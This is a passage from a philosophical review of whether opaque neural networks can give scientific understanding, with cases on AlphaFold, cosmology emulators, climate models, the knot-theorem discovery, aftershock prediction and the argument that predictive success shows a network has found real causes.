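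*Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in scientific discovery, treats uncertainty about the mechanism as more basic than uncertainty about how far a model's predictions might be off, which is what researchers usually measure. A model can predict very well while several mechanisms remain possible. *Position* proposes that anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should state the assumptions that single it out and test it in ways that could rule out the alternatives, such as interventions. Otherwise, they should report all the mechanisms that remain possible.

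Uncertainty about the cause doesn't depend on opacity, since the rule "severity is 0.8X" is transparent and leaves the cause just as uncertain. But opacity can make the uncertainty harder to remove. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* reviews work by Srećković and colleagues, who argue that scientists often can't extract the correlations a network uses, and so can't design experiments to find out which of them are causal.

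### Weights without a meaning

The philosopher Florian Boge writes in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that Sullivan's diagnosis "does not go far enough". His own diagnosis, which he developed in 2022, starts from a difference between a network's weights and the parameters of a traditional model.

One of his examples is the equation for a damped oscillation, which we can write as

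X″ + γX′ + ω²X = 0.

Here X′ is the rate at which X changes, and X″ is the rate at which X′ changes. If X is the position of a weight on a spring, γ represents friction and ω the natural frequency of the bouncing. Someone who knows this can work out that oiling the mechanism will lower γ and make the bouncing last longer. The same equation can describe the concentration of a chemical, in which case γ represents a different property of the system.

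Compare a small network, adapted from another of Boge's examples, that predicts whether a hallway light is on. There is a switch at each end of the hallway, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. The network computes

y = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − 2 max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0),

which is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. A network with quite different weights would do equally well:

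y = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂ − x₁, 0).

Both are right for every setting of the switches, and neither describes the wiring. People can read y as "the light is on" only because they decided beforehand what the inputs and output stood for. Boge holds that networks in general also get all their meaning from how people interpret their inputs and outputs, and that the weights in between are adjustable numbers without content.

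Boge distinguishes this from being unrealistic. Schelling's checkerboard is very unrealistic, but its counters stand for households and its threshold for a preference, so people can reason from the board to a city. Ordinary statistical models are closer to networks, because their parameters usually describe the data rather than what produced it, but a statistician can normally say that one parameter is the average and another the spread.

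One objection is that researchers have found units in image networks that respond to recognisable things, such as edges. Boge replies that a model is a tool people use to think about something, so talk of a model inside the network is only a metaphor until scientists construct an interpretation. This seems too strong, because a unit that responds to edges does so whether or not anyone has noticed. But he is still right that the modeller who wrote γ into the equation knew what it meant from the start, whereas researchers have to discover what a network's unit means.

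### How it learned and what it learned

Boge then distinguishes two things people may not know about a network. One is how it learns, meaning how training changes the function it computes. The other is what it has learned, meaning which features of the data make its predictions succeed. He thinks ignorance of the first resembles the familiar opacity of computer simulations and may do little harm to understanding, but ignorance of the second is what matters for understanding the world.

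Boge argues that the two are distinct because researchers can investigate one without the other. Some have tracked how much information each layer holds about the input and the answer during training, using artificial data that could have stood for almost anything. In particle physics, by contrast, he reports that Chang and colleagues erased information about particle masses from collision data and found that a network could no longer sort the collisions, which indicated that it had been using those masses. They did not need to know how training had produced this ability.

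According to Boge, conventional simulations don't have the second problem, because whatever makes their predictions succeed is in the program that people wrote. He also thinks this problem sets networks apart from all traditional models. That is doubtful, since other machine-learning methods that combine many parts can also leave people unable to say what a prediction depends on. But his argument requires only that networks often succeed by using features nobody has identified, not that they are unique in doing so.

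Chang and colleagues could recognise what their network had used because physicists already had the concept of a particle's mass. Boge worries most about discoveries for which no concept exists yet. Physicists might search for unknown particles with a network that learns from unlabelled data and flags unusual collisions. The flagged collisions could indeed be unusual, but if their pattern fits no existing theory, the physicists might not know how to describe it, let alone explain it. Developing the concepts to do so can take a long time. Michael Faraday took about two decades to work out his idea of magnetic lines of force.

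### Usefulness without resemblance

If a network's weights mean nothing, it may be unclear how the network could represent anything in the world. On one common view, a model represents its target by being similar to it. Networks do badly by this standard. For example, the skin-cancer network works on photographs resized to 299 by 299 pixels, and none of its calculations closely resemble the growth of a tumour.

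Sullivan replied to this worry in a 2024 paper, arguing that a model need not resemble its target. She compares networks to colour negatives. A negative looks less like a person than an ordinary photograph does, but someone who knows how to invert the colours can learn just as much from it. She borrows the philosopher James Nguyen's account, on which a toy model represents its target if people can use a key to translate facts about the model into true claims about the target. In Schelling's model, the board always becomes segregated, but the key has to translate this into the weaker claim that mild preferences make real cities susceptible to segregation.

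Sullivan expects the translation for the skin-cancer network to take two steps. An interpretability method would first turn the weights into features that people recognise. The key would then turn those features into a claim about moles, for example that certain differences in pigment can indicate melanoma. She adds, for anyone who rejects Nguyen's account, that an idealised model can help people understand what is possible even if it does not represent its target. Either way, she thinks people should look for particular simplifications that do harm instead of asking whether networks resemble the world.

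She is right that resizing an image simplifies it, but she is less convincing when she says that fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer, treat their inputs as independent. Nobody tells such a network how its inputs affect one another, but it can still learn how they jointly relate to the output, as the hallway network does with two switches.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, also thinks that networks represent their targets and are best understood as highly idealised models. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) takes the middle position that a network's individual parts need not represent anything, but the whole model can. This fits the hallway example well, because no weight stands for a wire, but each network as a whole correctly captures how the light depends on the switches.

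Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that people don't use networks as they use toy models. Scientists decide what each part of a toy model stands for and draw conclusions by reasoning about the parts, whereas with an ordinary network they run the calculation and accept the result. Interpretability methods may show that a network uses some piece of information, but Kieval thinks this mainly explains the network rather than the phenomenon. He proposes building theory into the network's design, which would give people reason in advance to expect its parts to stand for something.

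Sullivan concedes that people may not know the translation key for a given network, and that opacity may start to matter when they don't. This brings her close to Boge's position. Even a perfect key would not answer Jensen's worry, though. "Certain differences in pigment can indicate melanoma" is a true and useful claim about moles, but it states a regularity, not a cause.

### AlphaFold under three diagnoses

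Sullivan, Jensen and Boge would disagree about where the gap in understanding lies with AlphaFold2, the network whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold2 predicts that shape from the amino acid sequence. Boge notes that scientists had determined about 300,000 structures by experiment, while AI has now predicted over 200 million. He adds that people still want to know why a protein folds as it does.

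Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, illustrates the gap. Each of its chains holds a heme, a small iron-containing group. The heme is not part of the amino-acid sequence, and AlphaFold is given no information about it. Perrakis and Sixma, whom *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* quotes, observe that AlphaFold can still accurately predict the fold of a single haemoglobin chain, although this fold would never exist in nature on its own or without heme. They conclude that the network has learned the results of folding.

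Sullivan asks what evidence connects the network to the phenomenon. The evidence is strong for a protein's final shape, because researchers can compare predictions with measured structures, but weak for the process of folding. She proposes collecting evidence from outside the network that supports a particular account of that process.

On Jensen's view, researchers already know that a protein's shape depends on its sequence, and another million correct predictions would not show them why. To find out, they would have to study folding itself, for example by removing the heme from haemoglobin and observing what happens to the chain.

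Boge would ask what the network has learned from the sequences. His remedy is to identify the features it uses, find or invent concepts for them, and connect those concepts to what biologists know about proteins.

Either of these remedies can succeed without the other. AlphaFold2 also receives the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one during evolution often goes with a change in the other, so joint changes are a good sign that the two are close together. If researchers showed that the network relies on this, they would know something important about what it had learned, which is what Boge wants. But the changes in other species did not cause this chain to fold into its shape, so Jensen's uncertainty would remain. Conversely, biochemists might work out every step of folding in the laboratory and still not know how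 AlphaFold2 predicts the result.

### Whether mechanism uncertainty is a new name for link uncertainty

Sullivan could reply that Jensen has only renamed part of her view. In her 2022 paper, Sullivan defines link uncertainty as the extent to which a model fails to be "empirically supported and adequately linked to the target phenomena". Whether a link is adequate presumably depends on the question. AlphaFold2's record of predicting shapes correctly is an adequate link for someone who asks what shape a protein has, but someone who asks why the protein folds that way would need evidence about causes, which Jensen finds missing. Sullivan already treats the pneumonia network as a case of link uncertainty, so she never meant that accurate prediction was enough.

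This reply largely succeeds in defending Sullivan's definition. If "adequately linked" covers everything a correct explanation requires, mechanism uncertainty is a kind of link uncertainty. But the broad definition puts two different problems under one name. Schelling had a hypothesis and needed evidence for it, so surveys could help him. Users of a well-tested network already have plenty of evidence but need a hypothesis, which more evidence of the same sort won't supply. Jensen's term is useful because researchers can use it to identify which of these problems they face.

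The disagreement over how-possibly explanations is substantive, and Jensen has the better argument on this point. If people have no idea which causes lie behind a network's predictions, the network has not yet given them even a possible cause.

Her diagnosis nevertheless supports Sullivan's original claim about opacity. In the example of the blood protein, people could all read the rule without knowing whether the drug would work. If the missing knowledge is about causes in the world, making the network transparent will help only to the extent that it shows people which causes to look for.

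## Weaker gains: finding relevant factors and suggesting hypotheses

People can use a network to look for causes without examining its inner workings. They can run it many times to see which changes to the input alter the output. They can also take its successful predictions as a hint that there is something to discover, and then discover it by other means. Beisbart accepts that people can gain understanding either way. His strict conditions apply to someone who runs a network once and reads off a prediction, while the more optimistic philosophers mostly describe researchers who did much more.

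### Changing one thing at a time

In 1843 John Stuart Mill described what he called the method of difference, a procedure for finding causes. It compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance except one. If the phenomenon occurs in only one of them, the circumstance that differs is causally connected with it, usually as at least part of its cause. For example, if a baker makes two loaves in the same way except that one has no yeast, and only the loaf with yeast rises, the baker can conclude that the yeast helped it rise.

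A model lets researchers change one factor and compare the results, which they can't do with a century of real weather. Knüsel and Baumberger did this in 2020 with a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of simple tests to the input. A random forest is not a neural network. As Beisbart describes the study, the model had learned from data on monthly changes in the Earth's average surface temperature and on forcing, roughly the change in the net flow of energy into the atmosphere. Knüsel and Baumberger ran it once with the forcing that human activity causes and once without. Only the first run reproduced the observed warming. If the model correctly captures how temperature depends on forcing, it follows by the method of difference that human activity caused at least part of the warming.

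Beisbart thinks that a network could have produced a similar result, and that anyone who identifies a partial cause in this way gains some understanding. But a partial cause is much less than a full explanation, and the two runs do not reveal any law or mechanism by which forcing affects temperature. This matters little here, because climate scientists already know how greenhouse gases trap heat. They can use the random forest as evidence of what caused the warming, but would explain the warming in terms of carbon dioxide and infrared radiation.

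The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch makes the bolder claim that neural networks themselves use a method of this kind when they learn. In this method, which he calls variational induction, one varies the circumstances of a phenomenon, observes the effect, and infers a general relationship. Its main form is the method of difference. For example, a network that learns to forecast storms receives data on mornings that were followed by a storm and mornings that were not, and training reduces the influence of inputs that make no difference to the outcome. If Pietsch is right, a well-trained network has already picked out causally relevant factors, which would explain why researchers can recover them by changing the inputs.

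### How a hidden cause defeats the method

The climate model learned from a single history in which many things changed together. If someone trained a similar model on the number of philosophy papers published each year instead of on forcing, it would probably also reproduce the warming with the papers and fail to without them, because that number has risen along with the temperature. We wouldn't conclude that the papers caused the warming, because we already know that papers do not heat the atmosphere.

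Mill's method works only if the homogeneity condition holds, which means that changing the one circumstance must leave the other causes of the phenomenon unchanged. To see what happens when it doesn't hold, suppose researchers have records of 200 lakes and want to predict which will have a bloom of algae. Half the lakes are near farms, and fertiliser from the farms washes into the water and feeds the algae. Swallows nest in the farms' barns but have no effect on the algae.

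| | Many swallows | Few swallows |
|---|---|---|
| Lakes near farms | 56 of 80 had a bloom | 14 of 20 had a bloom |
| Lakes far from farms | 2 of 20 had a bloom | 8 of 80 had a bloom |
| All lakes | 58 of 100 had a bloom | 22 of 100 had a bloom |

A network whose only input is the number of swallows will learn to give a lake with many of them a 58% chance of a bloom and a lake with few a 22% chance. These forecasts will hold up on new lakes from the same region, but driving the swallows away would not prevent any blooms. Of the 100 lakes with many swallows, 80 are near farms, compared with only 20 of the others, so a change in the input also stands for a change in fertiliser. This is why the method of difference can mislead a researcher who changes the input from "many" to "few". The predicted chance falls by 36 percentage points, which seems to show that swallows help to cause blooms.

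Now suppose the researchers add a second input for whether there is a farm nearby. The network will learn that lakes near farms have a 70% chance of a bloom and other lakes a 10% chance, however many swallows there are. Its forecast will then depend on the farm input and no longer on the number of swallows. Pietsch has this sort of case in mind when he says that big data often meet the homogeneity condition, provided they cover all the causally relevant variables.

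Beisbart replies that the data people feed to networks often include only a few variables. To know that nothing important is missing, researchers must already know a lot about the correct explanation. In the example, they would have to suspect the fertiliser, and nothing in the first network's output would lead them to. (Even the second network only points to farms. It would take some chemistry to get from there to phosphate.)

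Galli (2023) objects to Pietsch more generally, arguing that any version of variational induction faces fundamental difficulties in inferring causes from observational data, because such data leave open which causal account is right. Pietsch answers her objections in *Big Data and Causation*. Buijsman, in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, is more hopeful about models built specifically for causal inference, but cites technical results showing that standard predictive models cannot perform it.

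Galli's worry seems right for records like those of the lakes. The first network was as accurate as any network with that input could be, but it still gave the wrong answer about what to do. The worry is much weaker if researchers have set the inputs themselves.

### Emulating the universe

Cosmologists work with data of that more favourable kind. They want to know why matter has gathered into galaxies and galaxy clusters as it has. Their simulations start with matter spread almost evenly and let gravity pull it together. How much it clumps, and on what scales, depends on the cosmological parameters, a handful of numbers that describe the universe as a whole. Telescopes do not measure most of these directly, so cosmologists look for the values that would have produced a universe like the one they see.

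This takes many simulations, and each one may follow more than 16 million particles. Trying every combination of ten values for five parameters would require 100,000 simulations. So cosmologists run a limited set, train an emulator on them, which is a model that needs less computation, and use it to estimate the results of the rest.

Meskhidze (2021) examines two of these in *Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?*. The Cosmic Emulator, from Heitmann and colleagues, uses Gaussian processes, a statistical technique for drawing smooth functions through known points. It needed only 37 simulations for training, and its results for ten test universes were within 1% of the simulated ones. PkANN, a neural network from Agarwal and colleagues, covers a wider range of parameter values and outperforms the Cosmic Emulator, but it needed about ten times as many training simulations.

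Cosmologists can run an emulator with many different inputs to find out which parameter values lead to the observed distribution of matter. The homogeneity condition is not much of a problem here, because the researchers chose the parameter values for the training simulations and spread them evenly over the possible combinations. No hidden cause could therefore make one parameter rise whenever another did. Beisbart also finds it plausible that the network tracks the right connections, since it learned from simulations that contain the underlying physics.

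Some cosmologists were less confident. Agarwal and colleagues conceded that one might see their approach as a black box that goes against the tradition of working from physics. Meskhidze instead describes it as "the method of ignoration", a phrase that James Clerk Maxwell discussed in 1879. Someone using this method leaves out details on purpose, because they make no difference to the question or because others have already dealt with them, whereas someone facing a black box doesn't know what goes on inside and is trying to find out what matters. Cosmologists have modelled gravity in the simulations, so they can ignore it in the emulator.

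Meskhidze then uses a distinction from Robert Batterman to ask which questions an emulator can help answer. One is why *our* universe has its particular distribution of matter. Cosmologists can use the emulator to identify the parameter values responsible, and she thinks it is just as explanatory as the simulations for this question. Another is why structures form at all, across a wide range of parameter values. The answer is that gravity amplifies small differences in density, and cosmologists need the simulations or the theory behind them to give that explanation.

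This is a sensible division, but it conflicts with her statement elsewhere in the article that emulators can provide whatever understanding the simulations provide. She also overstates the emulators' transparency. She says they have all three kinds that Creel distinguished, and for functional transparency she requires only that people know the emulator is a Gaussian process or a neural network. By that standard every network is functionally transparent, which Creel denies. Meskhidze doesn't need the claim, because anyone who doubts one of PkANN's answers can check it by running a simulation with the same parameter values.

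The cosmologists therefore come to understand that matter is spread as it is because of gravity and certain parameter values. The network finds the values but is not part of the explanation. With enough computing time, simulations could replace it without changing the explanation. PkANN resembles Sullivan's factorial program, whose user knows which function it computes and does not need to know how. Meskhidze does not extend her conclusion to all networks, and she says that people are right to worry when a network is used to answer causal questions and there is no underlying simulation to consult, which is the situation of anyone who uses Deep Patient.

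### Five measures of understanding

Perhaps a model can provide understanding to a degree. Jebeile, Lam and Räz (2020), in *Understanding Climate Change with Statistical Downscaling and Machine Learning*, propose five criteria for understanding that a model can meet more or less fully. They apply these to a climate model that Gentine and colleagues built in 2018.

That model modifies an older one, which divides the atmosphere into 8,129 cells about 100 kilometres wide and runs a small, detailed cloud simulation in each. These simulations are physically fairly realistic but slow. Gentine and colleagues ran the older model for two simulated years on a planet covered entirely by water. They trained networks on the first year to reproduce what the cloud simulations did, replaced the simulations with the networks, and compared the results with the older model's second year. The new model was about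 ten times faster, and its results agreed surprisingly well with the older model's. The table shows how Jebeile and colleagues think this change affected understanding.

| Criterion | What it asks | Effect of the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Can people vary the model and learn to anticipate how it behaves? | Lower, or at best no higher |
| Representational accuracy | Does the model capture the physical processes? | Lower, since the networks only imitate inputs and outputs |
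| Empirical accuracy | Do the results match observations? | About the same, but over longer periods |
| Physical consistency | Do the results respect known physics? | Lower, since the networks need not conserve energy or moisture |
| Domain of validity | Do people know where the model stops being reliable? | Probably lower, since the networks have never dealt with continents or a warmer planet |

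Jebeile and colleagues find that neural networks and statistical downscaling both improve accuracy but do somewhat worse on most of the other criteria, so they do not conclude that networks are uniquely bad for understanding. Statistical downscaling is an older family of methods that turns the coarse results of climate models into local forecasts by correcting them towards past observations. One such correction, used for Switzerland, tends to make temperature changes larger along the Alpine ridge and smaller in the valleys, for no straightforward physical reason.

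For Jebeile and colleagues, intelligibility depends on how many questions people can correctly answer about what would have happened if things had been different. Knüsel and Baumberger were after something close to this when they ran their model twice. Because they define intelligibility this way, Jebeile and colleagues reject Sullivan's claim that we need not understand networks any better than we do. A small change to an input can sometimes produce a large, spurious change in a network's output, and someone who did not know this might mistake a quirk of the network for a fact about clouds.

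The comparison with downscaling shows that climate science was not entirely transparent before networks arrived. But it does little to show that networks can explain phenomena, because downscaling itself explains little. As Beisbart points out, Jebeile and colleagues evaluate a whole climate model with networks inside it, and much of the understanding it offers comes from the physics in the rest of the model. Jebeile and colleagues are themselves sceptical about the networks, which were not designed to capture the processes behind the output.

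### Where a hypothesis comes from

A network can also help in a way that requires far less of it. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) notes that scientists keep making discoveries with opaque networks, even though someone reading the philosophical literature might conclude that doing good science with them is nearly impossible. He thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to what scientists do with the output.

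His solution relies on a distinction, associated with Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper, between the context of discovery and the context of justification. The first covers how people come up with an idea, and the second covers the reasons for believing it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves, so nobody has had to establish that the dream was reliable.

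Duede argues that opacity matters when scientists treat a network's output as a finding, because they then have to give reasons for believing it and the reasons are buried in the network. It need not matter if the output only guides them towards a hypothesis. He describes the process in roughly these steps:

1. Researchers suppose that some unknown relationship connects X and Y.
2. They collect data on X and Y.
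3. They train a network to predict Y from X.
4. They study how the network behaves.
5. They form a hypothesis about the relationship, refine it, and justify it by means that do not involve the network.

The network's accuracy in the third step gives the researchers a reason to keep looking. Duede thinks this kind of support is too weak to establish a scientific claim but strong enough to show which ideas are worth pursuing.

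### A theorem about knots

His first case comes from Davies and colleagues (2021), who used a network to look for new mathematics. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and two loops count as the same knot if one can be turned into the other without cutting it. An invariant is a property that stays the same however one deforms the knot. Some invariants describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number that carries information about the knot's shape. Mathematicians had imagined that the two kinds might be connected, but they had no proof and no definite idea how.

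Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. Duede reports that it was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing, so the invariants and the signature were probably related. The researchers then measured how strongly the network's error responded to small changes in each input. It responded most to three quantities, which were the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ, a complex number, and the longitudinal translation λ.

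From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. To take invented numbers, if λ = 20 and μ = 1 + 2i, then λ/μ = 4 − 8i and the slope is 4. They conjectured that the slope is close to twice the signature, constructed awkward knots that broke their first version of the conjecture, and revised it. The result was a theorem. There is a constant c such that, for every knot K of the relevant (hyperbolic) kind,

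|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³.

Here σ(K) is the signature, vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj(K) is a length that is small if that space is very narrow somewhere. In the invented example, the signature would be about 2 if the right-hand side were small.

The mathematicians proved this, and their proof doesn't rely on the network. The theorem would still be true even if a programming error had produced the 78%. To the extent that proofs provide understanding at all, those who follow this one can understand how the geometry of a knot limits its signature without using the network.

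One might object that the network was not really opaque, since the researchers found which inputs it relied on. Duede replies that people can read the inputs anyway, and that the measurement only saved time, because the mathematicians could have tried different combinations of inputs and seen which gave the best predictions.

This is a good reply when there are few inputs. There are 220 ways to choose three inputs from a dozen, but more than two billion ways to choose three from the 2,352 numbers in each image that Zhang and colleagues used. And in either case, the researchers would learn something new about the network, or about a series of networks. If they had known only that the first one was right 78% of the time, they would have had good reason to look for a theorem but much less idea what it should say. The network's opacity did not weaken the proof, but it could easily have hindered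 the search for the theorem.

### Aftershocks and a single neuron

Duede's second case has held up less well. Large earthquakes change the stress in the surrounding rock and set off smaller earthquakes, called aftershocks. Seismologists have good rules for how large the biggest aftershock will be and how quickly aftershocks become less frequent, but find it harder to forecast where they will occur. In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries and colleagues divided the ground into small blocks and trained a network to predict which would have aftershocks. The network had an AUC of 0.85, while the standard theory had an AUC of 0.583, not much better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

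The researchers then compared the network's map of likely aftershocks with maps of physical quantities. Three matched it very closely: the largest change in shear stress, the von Mises criterion (which engineers use to tell when a material will give way), and the total size of the separate changes in stress. According to Duede, geophysicists had not considered these relevant before. He concludes that an opaque network had "profound implications" for the theory of earthquakes, and that the improved theory's justification does not depend on the network.

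He adds that none of these quantities was an input to the network, so there is no reason to think that the network represents them. That is hard to maintain for the total, because DeVries and colleagues had given the network the sizes of the six separate stress changes, and the total is their sum. The match between the three quantities and the network's forecasts is also a fact about the network, and it leaves open whether the quantities help explain why rock breaks in one place and not another.

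Mignan and Broccardo re-examined this work a year later in *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (2019). They replaced the network of DeVries and colleagues, which had 13,451 adjustable weights, with a single unit much like the toy storm unit. The new unit had two free parameters and used no information about stress. Its inputs were the distance from the part of the fault that had broken and how far the two sides of the fault had slipped on average. Its AUC was also 0.85.

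So the network's success can be explained by the ordinary fact that aftershocks mostly happen near the original break, especially if the slip was large. Stress changes are also greatest near the break, so a map of them will look much like a map of distance from it. The network did show that the standard theory forecasts aftershock locations badly and that much better forecasts were possible. But seismologists hardly needed a deep network to find this out, and the case gives little support to the claim that the network led to a new understanding of the physics.

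Duede could accept all this. If scientists must justify a hypothesis without the network, they can also reject it without one, and Mignan and Broccardo never had to look inside the network. Still, the case shows that people who can't tell what a network is responding to may spend a long time pursuing a pattern that looks impressive but only reflects distance.

### A prediction tested on living cells

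Unlike Duede's two cases, a more recent one includes a laboratory experiment. *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* (2025), by researchers at Google and Yale University, describes C2S-Scale, a language model that represents a cell as a list of its genes in order of activity. One of the researchers' aims was to help the immune system notice tumours. Immune cells recognise a diseased cell by the protein fragments it displays on its surface, and many tumour cells display too few. The researchers wanted a drug that would increase this display only where interferon, an immune signal, was already present at a low level.

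They used the model to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, with and without the immune signals. The model predicted that silmitasertib, a drug that blocks the enzyme CK2, would have a strong effect with the signals and almost none without them. The researchers then tested the drug on a type of human cell that was not in the training data. The drug alone had no effect on the display, and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest effect. Together they increased the display by about half.

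The simulations and the experiment both used the method of difference, but the experiment provides stronger evidence. Changing the drug in the model might have brought in many correlations from the training data, as changing the number of swallows did in the lakes example. In the laboratory, the researchers could control the homogeneity condition by giving the drug to some cells and withholding it from otherwise similar ones.

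The biologists learned from this that the drug strengthens the effect of interferon in these cells. This gave them a partial cause to add to what they already knew about the enzyme. They still had to work out how blocking the enzyme leads a cell to display more fragments. An explanation of the extra fragments would mention the drug, the interferon and eventually those steps, but not C2S-Scale, whose forecast the experiment had made unnecessary.

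### Whether a good hint counts as understanding

Räz and Beisbart think that heuristic value is not enough to count as using a network to understand something, since even Kekulé's dream had that. Beisbart treats it as uncontroversial that networks are useful for discovery, and says that his conditions concern justification.

The comparison with dreams is a little harsh. Kekulé's dream gave him no evidence that benzene was a ring, whereas the network's 78% accuracy was evidence that a knot's geometry and its signature are connected. A mathematician who knew this before having the theorem already knew something about how parts of the subject are related. This would count as a small amount of objectual understanding, like the harbour master's understanding of the weather.

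But the charge is correct about *explanatory* understanding. If the mathematicians deleted their network, they would lose part of the historical record but keep the theorem, the proof and whatever understanding these provide. By contrast, if cosmologists deleted PkANN and all its results, they would lose their reason for believing that certain parameter values produced the observed distribution of matter, at least until they had run enough simulations to replace it. PkANN is therefore part of their evidence, even though it does not appear in the explanation.

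This is consistent with Duede's argument that opaque networks can lead scientists to well-justified results, such as the knot theorem. He never claims that the network explains anything. But his cases can't support the claim for which Sullivan most needs support, that an opaque model is enough for explanatory understanding. In each case, somebody had to find the explanation elsewhere, and the model was no longer involved by the time anyone understood the result.

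Scientists also cannot always keep a network in the context of discovery. Duede himself gives the prediction of protein shapes as an example where the network's output is the finding. A biologist who wants the shape of one protein usually cannot replace that output with a proven theorem, and may be using the network to avoid the months of laboratory work that an independent check would take.

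## Whether accurate prediction shows that a network has found the causes

A biologist who accepts AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's shape without checking it in the laboratory is relying on the network's record of success. Some philosophers argue that a network that gets many different things right must have picked up something real about how the world works, because otherwise its success would be a miracle. Beisbart thinks people usually don't know whether a network contains an explanation, but if these philosophers are right, its success could give people reason to believe that it does before anybody has found one.

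### The argument from success

Philosophers first made this argument about scientific theories. Hilary Putnam used it to defend scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least approximately true. He called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". The argument, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents it, is that scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be extraordinary if the theories were far from the truth.

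Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, apply this argument to AI. They conclude that a network's predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations" inside it. These are states that would count as representations of the target if they were also *about* it. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel had earlier argued for full representations, and they now prefer the weaker claim because it is easier to defend. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, criticise the argument and restate it in terms of probabilities. In words, it goes like this:

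1. A network that has captured its target is likely to succeed.
2. A network that has not captured its target is unlikely to succeed.
3. So a network that succeeds has probably captured its target.

Inferring from a network's success that it has captured its target only works if we also know something about how often networks succeed in general. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 networks have captured their targets, and that 90% of these succeed, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 90 of the successful networks have captured their targets and 90 have not, so a successful network has a 50% chance of having captured its target. Suppose instead that 340 of the 1,000 succeed. At the same rates, 300 networks must have captured their targets, since 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 700 = 340. Of the 340 successful networks, 270, or about 79%, have then captured their targets. The formal version of the argument therefore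 takes the overall rate of success as given.

The 10% is harder to defend because nobody has measured how often networks succeed without capturing their targets. For example, the network that forecast algal blooms from the number of swallows would do as well as any network could with that input on new lakes in the same region. If networks that miss the causes also succeed 90% of the time, success is no evidence that a network has found them.

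A network might predict well because it has learned causal structure, a stable correlation, or an accidental regularity. Testing it on new cases from the same source can expose many accidental regularities, but it can't distinguish a cause from a stable correlate, because both will still be present in those cases. To distinguish them, researchers need cases where the cause and the correlate don't occur together.

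Pizzochero and Ratti's own objection relies on an old distinction between predicting a fact and accommodating it. Astronomers' observation that the sun bends starlight was impressive support for general relativity because Einstein had not adjusted the theory to produce that result. If he had, the theory would merely have accommodated it. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that when a network correctly labels a new image from a familiar source, it is accommodating the image, even though it has never seen it. Training selected the network for its success with certain patterns, and the new image contains the same patterns, so it is unsurprising that the network labels it correctly.

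Selection explains how people came to have a successful network, but it does not seem to explain why the network succeeds. Similarly, a tennis tournament selects good players, but they win because of their strength and technique. However, a network could succeed by using a stable correlation, so its success does not show that it has found the causes.

The conclusion may also be weaker than it sounds. Pizzochero and Ratti take a quasi-representation to be close to what they call a real pattern, a regularity that allows a shorter description of the data. The link between barometers and storms is one such regularity. So even if the argument works, its conclusion could be true of a network that has captured only correlations like this one, and not their causes. *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* (2017) draws the opposite conclusion from the same successes, suggesting that they may favour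 anti-realism. It describes the outputs of networks as "naked predictions", numbers that come with no account of what exists.

### Whether a broader network would be more convincing

Beisbart allows that success over an extremely wide range of cases might one day show that a network tracks laws or causes, but he thinks present networks are too narrow for this and may rely on correlations. His description, published in 2025, does not fit every network in 2026. General-purpose language models answer questions about all the sciences, and protein models train on sequences from across the living world. But breadth is evidence that a network tracks laws or causes only if the network uses the same resources throughout. The range of Newton's mechanics was impressive because a few laws covered planets, tides and cannonballs. A thousand separate rules, each good for one kind of case, could cover the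 same range without containing any of those laws.

Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, argues that we should expect networks to be more like the thousand rules. A deep network can fit its data in many ways, and he thinks training usually finds a patchwork first. Once the predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to replace it with something unified. He allows that networks can unify, but typically only when something strongly favours simpler solutions. If he is right, accurate prediction across many cases is by itself weak evidence that a network has found the causes.

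A broad training set also makes it harder to find a case that is new to the network. Pizzochero and Ratti tried to measure this for ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million weights that Meta developed. They took 300 proteins that had entered a public database in 2026, about five years after the model's training data ended. They hid 15% of the amino acids in each and had the model fill them in. For each correct answer, they calculated a score,

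S = (average distance to the k most similar training cases) / √2,

where the distance is between the model's internal descriptions of two proteins. A score of 0 would mean that the new protein coincided with training examples, and 1 would mean that it was as different as possible. With k = 10 and a sample of 10,000 older proteins standing in for the training data, the median score was 0.17 and the highest was 0.43. Pizzochero and Ratti conclude that most of the proteins were close to what the model had trained on.

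This score measures distance between the network's internal descriptions of cases. A network that had found the real causes and ignored everything else would give similar descriptions to any two cases with the same causes, however different they looked, so a new case with familiar causes would get a low score. A low score is therefore compatible both with the new case merely resembling familiar ones and with the network having found the causes, which is the success realists have in mind.

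Breadth is even weaker evidence for general-purpose language models, because they have trained on physics textbooks. If one predicts an orbit correctly, it may be applying a law that people wrote down. The prediction would then be another case of what Beisbart calls "explanation in, explanation out", and would not show that predicting well leads a network to find laws on its own.

### Moving a network to another hospital

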